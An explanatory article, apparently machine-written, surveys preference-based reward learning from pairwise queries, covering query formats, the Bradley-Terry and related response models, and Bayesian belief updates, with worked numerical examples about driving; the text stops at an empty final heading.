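# Learning Rewards from Pairwise Preference Queries: The Method of Sadigh et al. (2017) and Its Successors

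## What a preference query is and why it is asked

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for finding out how a person wants a machine to behave. The person compares examples of the machine's behaviour, rather than writing rules or showing it what to do, and an algorithm (the learner, from here on) infers from their answers what they value. Roboticists use these methods for cars and robot arms, and developers of language models use a closely related method.

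In a *preference query*, a person sees a set of candidate behaviours, usually two, and picks the best or ranks them. In a typical query, the person watches two short drives, each a few seconds long, in which a car comes up behind a slower one on a motorway. Both drives begin from the same point, and the slower car moves the same way in each. In drive A, the car behind pulls out late and passes at speed. In drive B, it eases off and leaves a wide gap. The person then picks the drive they prefer.

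Each drive is a *trajectory*, a finite sequence of states (where the cars are and how fast they are going) and actions (steering, braking, accelerating). What the two drives share, the starting state and the movements of the other car, is the *scenario*. A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory. For driving, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, give average speed and the smallest distance to the closest car as examples. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each trajectory a score, and the machine tries to act so that the score is high. Much of the work on robots takes the score to be a weighted sum of the features:

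R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its d feature values, and w is the list of *reward weights*, which determine how much each feature counts.

Some invented figures show what an answer reveals. Suppose drive A averages 25 metres per second and comes within 4 metres of the other car, while drive B averages 20 and never comes closer than 12. With a weight of 1 on speed and 0.5 on distance, A scores 27 and B scores 26. Raise the weight on distance to 1 and B wins by 32 to 29. The two drives tie where 5w₁ = 8w₂. So if the person picks B, and their choices follow the score exactly, a metre of clearance must be worth more to them than 0.625 metres per second of speed. They never had to think about weights to tell the learner so. (Real choices follow the score only loosely, and the methods allow for this by assuming a probability for each answer.)

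### Why not write the reward down, or show it?

The weights are hard to choose by hand. The features of a drive are easy to list, but few people could say how much clearance they would give up for a given gain in speed, and for many tasks even the features are unclear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows exactly what that function should be. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted.

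The obvious alternative to asking for preferences is asking for demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that performance is nearly optimal. This works only if the person can perform the task well. Many robot arms have seven joints, which few people can coordinate at once. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot by guiding its arm by hand, by joystick and by hand gestures. Guiding by hand gave the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload, but required people to keep track of the whole arm and not just the gripper. Long tasks with a lot of contact, such as wrapping a cable, were difficult with all three methods. Sometimes a person can't demonstrate the task at all. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where the goal is a pattern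 of the whole swarm and no one can say what a single robot should do to produce it.

Although most adults can drive, a person's driving may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 people drive a simulated route. In a later session, the same people rode as passengers through parts of the route in four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the styles they preferred were on the whole more defensive than the way they drove (p = .0121). Participants often did not notice this difference, which makes it harder to rely on demonstrations. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they *thought* was closest to their own, and between 46% and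 67% were wrong about which style that was.

The study was small. The participants were students, the simulator did not move, and the significance test pooled about sixty choices from only 15 people, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. When the four tasks were tested separately, the difference was significant in only two. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that more or cleaner demonstrations would solve the problem, because they would only record the wrong thing more accurately. It does not show that comparisons are the remedy, because Basu and colleagues measured preference with ratings on a seven-point scale.

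Ratings are the other natural source, and the case against them is less one-sided. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, which led to much of the later work on robots, that people find it hard to assign a numerical reward to a trajectory. People also use rating scales differently, so an average score reflects the raters' habits as well as the quality of the item. The cleanest recent test of ratings against comparisons is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts, five to each category of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by scores from 1 to 5 and in pairs. The experts agreed with one another more when they compared paintings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. There were many more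 comparisons than ratings (45,900 to 3,750), but the experts still agreed more on comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalized the counts.

Paintings differ from trajectories, and agreement between experts differs from one person's consistency. But *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the wider literature and found that most published results also favour comparisons, with one dissenting paper, Wang and Shah (2019). It also describes two advantages of ratings. The first is that a rating takes a click, while a comparison requires keeping two items in mind, which is tiring when the items are videos. The second is that ratings are absolute. A person who has to choose between two dangerous drives will choose one, and the answer won't show that both were unacceptable.

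A machine that only has to choose the best of its available trajectories can do so despite that last loss, because it needs only an ordering. The loss matters a good deal if somebody wants to know whether the best trajectory is good enough. Fageot and colleagues prefer to collect both ratings and comparisons, and they model a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. They describe a setting where the order of the top few items matters most and the learner concentrates its comparisons on those items. In that setting, a mixture of ratings and comparisons works better than either alone for the same budget.

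### The price of a comparison

Each comparison yields little information. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. A score from 1 to 5 could carry up to 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5), and a demonstration supplies an entire trajectory. Ten two-way answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate reward functions, which is not many when there are several weights and each can take any value. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, called preference-based learning very inefficient for this reason and proposed combining it with demonstrations.

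One bit is also only the ceiling. If the learner can already predict that the person will pick drive B with probability p, the answer will on average carry no more than

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is one half. At p = 0.9 it has fallen to 0.47, and at p = 0.99 to 0.08.

The person who picked drive B must have a ratio of distance weight to speed weight above 0.625. If the next query offers a drive that is 1 metre per second faster but passes 10 metres closer, the two options tie at a ratio of 0.1, so the person will choose the slower drive and the answer will add no information. If the faster drive is instead 2 metres per second faster and passes 1 metre closer, the options tie at a ratio of 2. The answer to this query cannot be predicted, and either reply rules out a good part of the ratios that were still possible.

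The choice of the next question therefore matters a great deal. In *active learning*, the learner uses what it already knows to choose its own data. The case for doing this is unusually strong with comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), a study of how to find the top items in a set on a small budget, describes ratings as often cheaper and easier than comparisons and notes that a comparison's usefulness depends heavily on which items it pairs. Once the contenders for the top are known, comparisons can be far better than ratings at putting them in order.

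Sadigh and colleagues also used preference queries because the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. If no query involves a car cutting in, the learner gets little information about how the person weighs that situation. Such moments may be rare in recorded driving, but a learner that composes its own queries can include them.

However, an answer can be unpredictable without being informative. When two drives are nearly identical, for example, people choose between them almost at random. Much of the later work on choosing queries addresses this problem.

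### From psychophysics to robots

Measuring by comparison is much older than robotics. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which places items on a scale using only judgements of which of two is greater. He applied it to the perceived intensity of physical stimuli and also to attitudes and values. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model that most reward learning now uses. Each item has a positive score, and its chance of winning a comparison is its score divided by the sum of the two items' scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model in the 1920s to rank chess players who had not all played one another.

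These models can be used to interpret a set of answers, and by about 2010 researchers in other fields were also using them to decide what to ask. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh did so to help people find the look they wanted in computer-generated images, and Viappiani and Boutilier did so for recommender systems. Akrour and colleagues applied the idea to controlling machines. In their method, the machine tries a policy (a rule for choosing actions), an expert says whether the result is better than the best so far, and the algorithm fits a weighted sum of behavioural features to all the answers to date. It then chooses the next policy to try by estimating how good the better of that policy and the current best is likely to be.

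They tested it on two standard simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting doses in a cancer treatment. On both, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 trials, with one bit of feedback from the expert per trial, although inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert demonstration. The expert in these experiments was a formula, so its answers were not affected by fatigue or changes of mind. The goal was a good policy, and an accurate reward function was only a means to it. Some later methods reverse that priority.

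When people are forced to choose between two options they find about equal, they answer noisily, and averaging out the noise takes more questions. In *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) therefore let people answer "about equal" and treated that answer as evidence that the person values the two options nearly equally. In their user study, this method needed fewer queries than forcing a choice and was almost as accurate.

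Two papers in the summer of 2017 then set the direction for most of what followed. Sadigh and colleagues kept the reward simple, a weighted sum of five driving features chosen by hand, and focused on making each question informative. Their algorithm built the pairs of trajectories from scratch, and each person in the user study answered ten questions. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a neural network to output the reward, without hand-chosen features. A network has vastly more numbers to fit than five weights, so they needed far more answers, from several hundred to several thousand per task. They made this practical by using clips of one or two seconds, which people could compare in three to five seconds. A whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, who had asked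 about whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human effort.

Both methods run the same loop. In the version with weights, the learner keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the reward weights. It chooses a query by some *selection rule*, such as picking the question whose answer it can least predict. After the person answers, the learner updates the belief, raising the probability of weights that make the answer likely and lowering that of the others. The posterior from one question is the prior for the next. In the version with a neural network, the learner instead refits the network to all the answers so far. The loop repeats until there are no more questions or the person no longer wants to answer. Someone then has to check whether a machine that optimizes the learned reward behaves as the person wanted.

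## Deciding what to show and what to ask

The designer must decide what a question consists of before the learner can search for a good one. Showing the person more or asking them for more usually makes each answer more informative, but also takes them more time or thought.

### What the person compares

An option can be a single action, a short clip or a whole trajectory. A single action, such as one touch of the brake, is the quickest to look at, but the person judging it must imagine what follows. A whole trajectory shows the consequences, but the learner can't tell which moment decided the answer. Most work on robots uses clips of a few seconds, long enough for one manoeuvre. Clips also widen the choice of features. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for preference-based learning, point out that when people judge trajectories rather than separate states, a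 feature can describe the trajectory as a whole. The smallest distance to another car is one such feature, since it has no value at a single instant.

People usually watch the options on video. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, cites earlier findings that for simple tasks, people give much the same feedback on a recording as on a robot in the room.

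The scenario normally stays the same for both options. The reason is visible in the difference between their scores:

R(A) − R(B) = w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B))

Only features that differ between the two drives affect the answer. Suppose drive A takes place on an empty road and drive B in heavy traffic. A has a wide clearance whatever the car does, and a person who picks it may just like empty roads. If the road and the other cars are the same in both drives, every difference comes from the car's own actions, which are all it will be able to choose between later. A shared scenario helps but isn't essential. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset their simulated robots to a chosen state, so their clips generally began from different ones. They acknowledged that this made the answers harder to interpret, but their method still worked.

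### How the person may answer

The one-bit ceiling on a two-way choice rises with the number of possible answers, as the base-2 logarithm of that number.

| What the person does | Clips to watch | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Picks one of two, or "about equal" | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Picks the best of four | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Ranks four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
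| Watches an opening clip, picks one of two continuations, then one of two further continuations | 5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Picks one of two and names which of seven features decided it | 2 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Sets a slider with 21 positions between two | 2 | 21 | 4.4 |

The "about equal" button takes the least effort to add, because people don't have to watch anything extra. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) say in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that it also makes the question easier. But people may press it either because they value the options equally or because they can't weigh them against each other, as when one drive is safer and the other gets them to hospital sooner. Economists call the first indifference and the second incompleteness. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), an experiment with six interfaces, counts them separately.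 A learner that treats every "about equal" as equal reward will draw a false conclusion when the person couldn't weigh the options.

When the options are videos, the number of clips is a fair first measure of effort, and by that measure choosing the best of K soon becomes less efficient. Going from two options to four doubles the number of clips and also doubles the most information an answer can give, from one bit to two, but going from four to eight doubles the clips again and adds only one more bit. Full rankings can give much more information, at most 0.5 bits per clip with two options, 1.15 with four and 1.9 with eight.

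A ranking of four clips settles all six pairs among them but provides only 4.6 bits of information, because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to ask about A and C. Asking about every pair is therefore wasteful. One of the baselines in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* compared all 153 pairs among 18 items, although a complete ordering of 18 items contains less than 53 bits.

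Rankings can also separate two reward functions when the answers come from two people with different tastes, or from one person with two moods. Pairwise choices alone are not enough to do this, so *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses rankings of more than two trajectories.

Counting clips doesn't measure the effort of deciding between them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because people are *assumed* to find them easier than scores. Measurements of effort across different forms of comparison are also scarce. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) timed 21 crowd workers as they chose AI-generated pictures for a magazine cover. Choosing between two pictures took 2.8 seconds on average, and a full ranking took 11.5. Picking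 out and ordering only the top three took longest, at 16.7 seconds, probably because people first had to decide which pictures to rank. Times for both kinds of ranking varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 14 seconds.

A ranking that takes four times as long as a pair must carry more than four bits to be worth the time. A ranking of four items just exceeds that, while a ranking of three, at 2.6 bits, does not. But people take in a still picture at a glance. With videos, watching takes up more of the total time, so rankings may take relatively less time, though the person has more to remember. The workers' ratings of mental effort did not match the time taken. On a five-point scale, they gave full rankings 2.25 and pairs 2.75. Chen and colleagues tested each form only against a new method of their own, so the difference may be chance.

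### Comparing groups

A visual interface can let a person judge many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around a ring-shaped chart that places similar behaviours on the same branch. The person clicks on two branches to see their clips side by side, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to what they want. From groups of m and n clips, the system generates one labelled pair for each clip in the larger group, so every clip in both groups appears at least once. Using all m × n pairs often left the trained robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

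Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work tried this interface and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs and made slightly fewer errors (10.8% against 12.8%), measured against a goal the researchers gave them. Robots trained on the group answers earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot called the group interface more cognitively demanding.

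The 86.7% figure can mislead because it counts generated pairs, not human judgements. When the system proposes two groups of eight clips and the person accepts them unchanged, there are only two possible answers, so the response still carries at most one bit. The system nevertheless records eight preferences, all of which depend on the assumption that every clip in the better group beats its partner in the other.

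Kompatscher and colleagues simulated people answering 400 comparisons in each of six tasks. Group comparisons chosen by the algorithm yielded about 1,200 pairs. On average, they produced somewhat better robots than single pairs did, but the difference was not significant. When every method was limited to the same number of *pairs*, these group comparisons did significantly worse than single pairs, so a pair taken from a group answer was less useful than a pair judged directly.

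Results were better when the simulated person chose the groups. The average normalized reward was then 69% higher than with single pairs. When the number of pairs was equal, the method still had the highest average, but its lead over single pairs was no longer significant. However, the simulated person used the true rewards to choose groups that spread the comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good. A real person has to find such comparisons by eye. Participants in the user study did so about a third of the time and otherwise followed the system's suggestions, as instructed.

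*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) gives some support for letting people explore, though with a different kind of interface. Participants looked for robot behaviours to serve as four signals, either by answering queries or by browsing freely. Answering a query took 27 seconds on average, while each behaviour they tried out when browsing took 9 seconds. Trying one behaviour while ignoring others is also a weak sign of preference. However, participants spent longer browsing in total, 654 seconds against 415 for answering queries.

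Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing trained, attentive users fewer than 200 clips per round. Within those limits, they taught a simulated robot to do a double backflip in 34 minutes.

### When the preference changes

All these forms assume that the person wants the same thing throughout. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives a driving example where this assumption fails. Another car cuts in, and the person prefers to slow down and let it in. This annoys them, so the next time it happens they would rather close the gap. A learner that fits a single set of weights treats the contradiction between these two answers as noise.

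A *hierarchical query* keeps the two moments together. It opens with a clip that sets the scene. The person then chooses between two continuations of that clip, and then between two continuations of the one they chose. The learner estimates a set of weights for each of two moods, and a third set that describes how recent events move the person between them.

This takes a lot of effort. The person watches five clips to give at most two bits of information, and with five features the learner has to find 15 numbers instead of five. In simulation it found them, over runs of 600 to 2,000 queries. In a study, ten participants rated drives based on the learned weights highly and drives based on altered weights lower. But the two moods differed little, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart, and people's ratings did not depend significantly on the mood they were supposed to be in. The researchers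 suggest that legal driving leaves little room for moods to differ, and that a simulator may not make anyone angry. Both explanations are plausible, but the central idea still lacks support from real people. For a short task in a stable setting, ordinary pairs are the better choice.

### Asking why

A designer can ask more about the same two clips instead of showing new ones. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) followed each choice with a *feature query*, which asked the person which feature was most responsible for their preference. If the person picks the slower drive and names distance to other cars, the learner can raise the weight on distance. With only the choice, it would have to spread the credit over every feature that differed between the two drives.

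The study used seven driving features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query attached, and could skip the feature query. The learner derived one reward function from each set of answers. In ten new situations, each student then chose between the best drives under the two reward functions. They picked the drive based on feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency.

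The result is large for such a small study, but the study compared equal numbers of queries, and the richer queries take more effort to answer. Twenty richer queries contain up to 40 answers, with a combined ceiling nearly four times that of 20 plain comparisons, so the study does not show whether people would do better to spend the extra time on more plain comparisons. The method also needs features that a person can recognize and name, such as lane position. People often cannot do this with the features a neural network extracts from camera images.

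People seemed to choose more reliably when they were also asked the feature question. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated the *rationality coefficient*, which measures how consistently a person picks the option with the higher reward. It was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature query. Under the usual response model, if two drives are half a unit of reward apart, a person would pick the better one 69% of the time with the first coefficient and 94% with the second. Thinking about reasons may have helped, and most of the participants believed it did. But the algorithm also chose different pairs when it asked feature queries, and these were easier to judge because they differed in only a few features.

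In their simulations, they also let people answer "I don't know" to feature questions they were unsure of. In the case they examined, this raised the probability the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. The probability fell to 0.23 when they also built these answers into the learner's model of the person, so that it could avoid questions likely to go unanswered. The researchers had expected the better model to help, and suspected that it interacted badly with the rule that selected the queries.

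A learner can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. Some participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) found this cue helpful, while others felt confined to one feature when they wanted to balance several.

### Asking how much

A choice shows which drive is better but not by how much. Wilde and colleagues replaced the buttons with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory, through indifference, to a strong preference for the other. If people used it without error, each answer would give the learner far more information than a choice, which only rules out the weights on one side of a boundary. A slider position between the ends would give an equation, in which the difference in reward equals a fraction, set by the position, of the difference the person regards as strong. People differ in what they regard as strong, so the learner has to estimate this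 along with the weights.

The slider clearly helped in tests on simulated drivers with ten features. The researchers measured weight alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when they point the same way. When the learner chose questions for how informative they were, alignment after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a three-way choice that included "about equal". With random questions, it was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the three-way choice.

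The results with real people were more mixed. In two experiments, with 18 and 14 participants, people taught a robot arm to serve a drink by answering ten questions in each condition. The model trained on slider answers predicted their answers to ten further questions better than the model trained on three-way choices did (p < .001). In the main analysis, though, those further questions also used the slider, which may have favoured the slider-trained model. People were about equally satisfied with the robot's final trajectory under both methods. They found the three-way choice slightly but consistently easier, and did not find the slider more expressive.

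The slider had 21 positions, so an answer could convey at most 4.4 bits, but people don't set it that precisely. After pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of a person's error at 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. At that level, about a third of answers land more than three positions from the intended one. This error removes much of the slider's apparent advantage over three buttons, although its better predictions suggest that some remains. A slider makes sense when each question takes a lot of time or effort and the aim is an accurate reward function. The three buttons did as well when the aim was only to find a good trajectory.

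### Timing the answer

People usually decide faster when one option is much better, so their response times reveal something about the strength of a preference without an extra question. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence for the two options builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two barriers, and the person gives the corresponding answer. The drift, the average speed of this build-up, is the difference in reward between the options. The distance to the barriers reflects the person's caution. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) explains that a cautious person needs more evidence and so answers more slowly but more consistently.

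If one ignores the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows. Timing can therefore be added to the usual methods without giving up their account of the choices. With drift μ, barriers at a distance a on either side of the start and random fluctuations of unit size, the formulas are:

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ))

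average decision time = (a/μ) · tanh(aμ)

Let a be 1, and compare a pair of drives that differ by 3 units of reward with a pair that differ by 5. The person picks the better drive 99.8% of the time in the first pair and more than 99.99% in the second, so you could not distinguish the two strengths of preference with any realistic number of choices. But the average decision time is 40% shorter for the second pair, at 0.20 instead of 0.33. Decision times add the most information about strength of preference when one option is much better, whereas choices are most informative about it when the options are close.

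Coding the two choices as +1 and −1 and dividing the average choice by the average response time gives μ/a, which is proportional to the difference in reward. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses this ratio and notes that even experiments not designed to study timing usually have time stamps from which response times can be recovered. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new person from a set of their answers, without retraining. It proves that two-way choices alone are not enough to do this for every possible reward function, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

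These results depend on the drift-diffusion model, which may not fit well when people compare robot videos. The model divides response time into a fixed period for taking in the question and the time spent deciding. But someone comparing two drives may replay one, look away, or decide before the clip ends. A slow answer can also come from a careful person rather than a weak preference. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times as a proxy for the strength of a preference, acknowledges that the relationship is complex. Response times are worth recording because they require no extra effort from the person, but a learner should compare them only within one person and among clips of similar length.

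## Turning an answer into a belief about the reward

Whatever form the answer takes, the learner needs a *response model*, which gives the probability of each possible answer under any candidate reward function. The learner can then work back from the person's answer to the reward functions that make it likely.

### From reward to choice

The standard model treats a choice as a judgement with some error in it. The person forms an impression of each drive equal to its reward plus a random error ε, and picks the drive that made the better impression. They therefore pick A when

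R(A) + ε_A > R(B) + ε_B

or, rearranged, when ε_B − ε_A is less than R(A) − R(B). The errors need a distribution, and the usual choice is the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors falls below any value x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the *logistic function*. Putting the difference in reward in place of x gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ)), where φ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

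This is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write an item's positive score as the exponential of its utility. If the two drives have scores e^R(A) and e^R(B), the formula above is A's score divided by the sum of both. When the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. When A's reward is higher by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, 88%.

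Thurstone's older model uses normally distributed errors instead. The two curves are similar near the middle, but large errors are rarer under the normal distribution, so one surprising answer counts more against the weights that made it unlikely. Bıyık uses both models in different parts of the thesis, and chose the logistic model for an exoskeleton study because heavier tails had worked better in practice.

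The size of the errors differs between people and tasks, and the rationality coefficient β allows for this:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · φ))

At β = 0 the person answers at random, and as β grows they pick the better drive more reliably. β is the inverse of the spread of the errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) recovers the plain Bradley–Terry formula by setting that spread to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the version with β as the standard one for training language models on human comparisons.

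### Best of several, and rankings

The formula extends to a choice among K drives:

P(pick ξ_k) = exp(β R(ξ_k)) / [exp(β R(ξ_1)) + … + exp(β R(ξ_K))]

The odds of picking A over B are then the same whatever else is on the screen. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this property an axiom of choice, but it can fail badly when options resemble each other. Suppose a person likes drives A and B equally and picks each half the time. If a third drive is added that differs from B only by a slight wobble of the steering, the formula gives each drive one chance in three, but the person will probably still pick A about half the time. A learner that relies on the formula will therefore overestimate A. Queries with more than two options should avoid near-duplicates for this reason.

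For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model repeats the same choice. The person picks the best of all K drives, then the best of those left, and so on, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

P(ξ_1 ≻ ξ_2 ≻ … ≻ ξ_K) = ∏ₖ exp(β R(ξ_k)) / [exp(β R(ξ_k)) + … + exp(β R(ξ_K))]

If three drives have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1, the person puts the best drive first with probability 0.665 and then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.731. The correct ranking therefore has probability 0.49, and the reverse ranking has probability 0.02. With two drives, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

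A simpler method splits a ranking into pairs and treats each pair as a separate answer. Fang and colleagues explain that this can give a usable estimate of the utilities, even though the pairs depend on one another. But the method is a poor way to form a belief, because the learner counts some evidence twice and becomes too confident.

### "About equal"

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, add a third answer to the two-way choice by means of a *minimum perceivable difference*, δ. The person picks a drive only if it seems better by more than δ, and otherwise answers "about equal". With β = 1, the probabilities are:

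P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w · φ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w · φ))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

The three probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of "about equal" is 0 when δ = 0. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their experiments. With that setting, if two drives have the same reward, the person says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each drive 27% of the time. If A is better by 2, the person picks A 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% of the time and picks B 5% of the time. People differ in how small a difference they notice, and the learner can estimate δ for each person along with the weights.

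### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a new belief. For a query Q and an answer q,

P(w | Q, q) = P(q | Q, w) · P(w) / P(q | Q)

Each candidate w starts with its prior probability, P(w). The learner multiplies this by the probability of the observed answer under w, then divides each product by the sum of the products over all candidates so that the results add up to 1. If errors in different answers are independent, the learner can repeat this update after every answer, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the result.

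Zhao (2024) teaches the rule with six candidate weight vectors in the lecture slides *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*. The example here uses four, which is few enough to follow every step by hand. Let the features be speed and the gap to the next car, each rescaled so that one unit is a typical amount of variation. The candidates are (1, 0), for a person who cares only about speed; (0, 1), for a person who cares only about the gap; and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), for two people who care about both. Each has a prior probability of 0.25. In the query, drive A is 2 units faster than drive B but leaves a gap 2 units smaller, so φ = (2, −2). The person picks A, then picks B when the learner asks the same question again.

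| Weights (speed, gap) | w · φ | Probability of answering A | Belief after A | Belief after A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.152 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.152 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.201 | 0.348 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.348 |

For the first row, 0.25 × 0.881 is 0.220. The four products add up to 0.5, and dividing 0.220 by 0.5 gives 0.440. For the second answer, the learner starts from the fourth column and multiplies by the probability of B, which is 0.119 for the first row.

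After the first answer, the belief favors speed but does not rule out any candidate. A learner that must act now needs a single set of weights. The most probable candidate is (1, 0), which would make the car ignore the gap after just one answer. The average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, is about (0.80, 0.40), which still gives the gap half as much weight as speed. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Coefficients* that the average has the smallest expected squared error, though they use it to combine several specialized generative models to suit one user.

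The second answer contradicts the first and makes the learner less certain. The probability of (1, 0) falls from 0.440 to 0.152, and that of (0, 1) rises to the same value. The uncertainty, which had fallen from 2 bits to 1.75 after the first answer, rises to 1.89. All four candidates remain possible. If the learner had treated answers as infallible, the first would have eliminated (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the second would have eliminated the other two, leaving none.

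It did not return to 2, because the contradiction is informative. A person who cared only about speed, or only about the gap, would probably have given the same answer twice. Someone who finds the two drives nearly equal could easily give both answers, so the belief moves towards the two balanced candidates. A single "about equal" answer has nearly the same effect. With δ = 1, it gives each of the balanced candidates a probability of 0.335 and each of the others 0.165.

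All this assumes that the person's errors are independent. If the person overlooked the third car in the scene both times, the second answer would repeat the first mistake, and the learner would wrongly count it as confirmation.

### Trusting the person too much

The example used β = 1. If the learner assumes β = 5, answer A has a probability of 0.00005 under (0, 1), and the belief in that candidate falls from 0.25 to about 1 in 44,000. This would be sensible if the person were that consistent. But suppose (0, 1) is the truth, the person's true β is 1, and the first answer was a slip, which happens 12% of the time. Suppose also that the person then answers B every time the learner repeats the question. (0, 1) becomes the most probable candidate after four such answers if the learner assumes β = 1, but only after 63 if it assumes β = 5.

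Setting β too low only slows learning. At β = 0.2, the first answer gives the candidates probabilities of 0.299, 0.201, 0.240 and 0.260, which are in the same order as before but closer together.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found this asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks and recommend erring on the low side. They also prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. Much of the earlier work left the coefficient at 1, but Ghosal and colleagues estimated it by giving the person a known reward to pursue, asking for five answers, and repeating this with three other rewards. When the simulated answers were very noisy, using the estimate produced much better learned rewards than using 1, and about as good as using the true coefficient. A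 person may be more or less consistent about an assigned goal than about their own tastes, so an estimate made this way may not fit answers about those tastes.

Another way to limit the damage from a slip is to assume that people answer at random some of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Christiano and colleagues set this share at 10% and assumed that people follow the formula otherwise. The probability of either answer to a two-way question then stays between 5% and 95%, so a single answer can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 19.

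### What comparisons cannot determine

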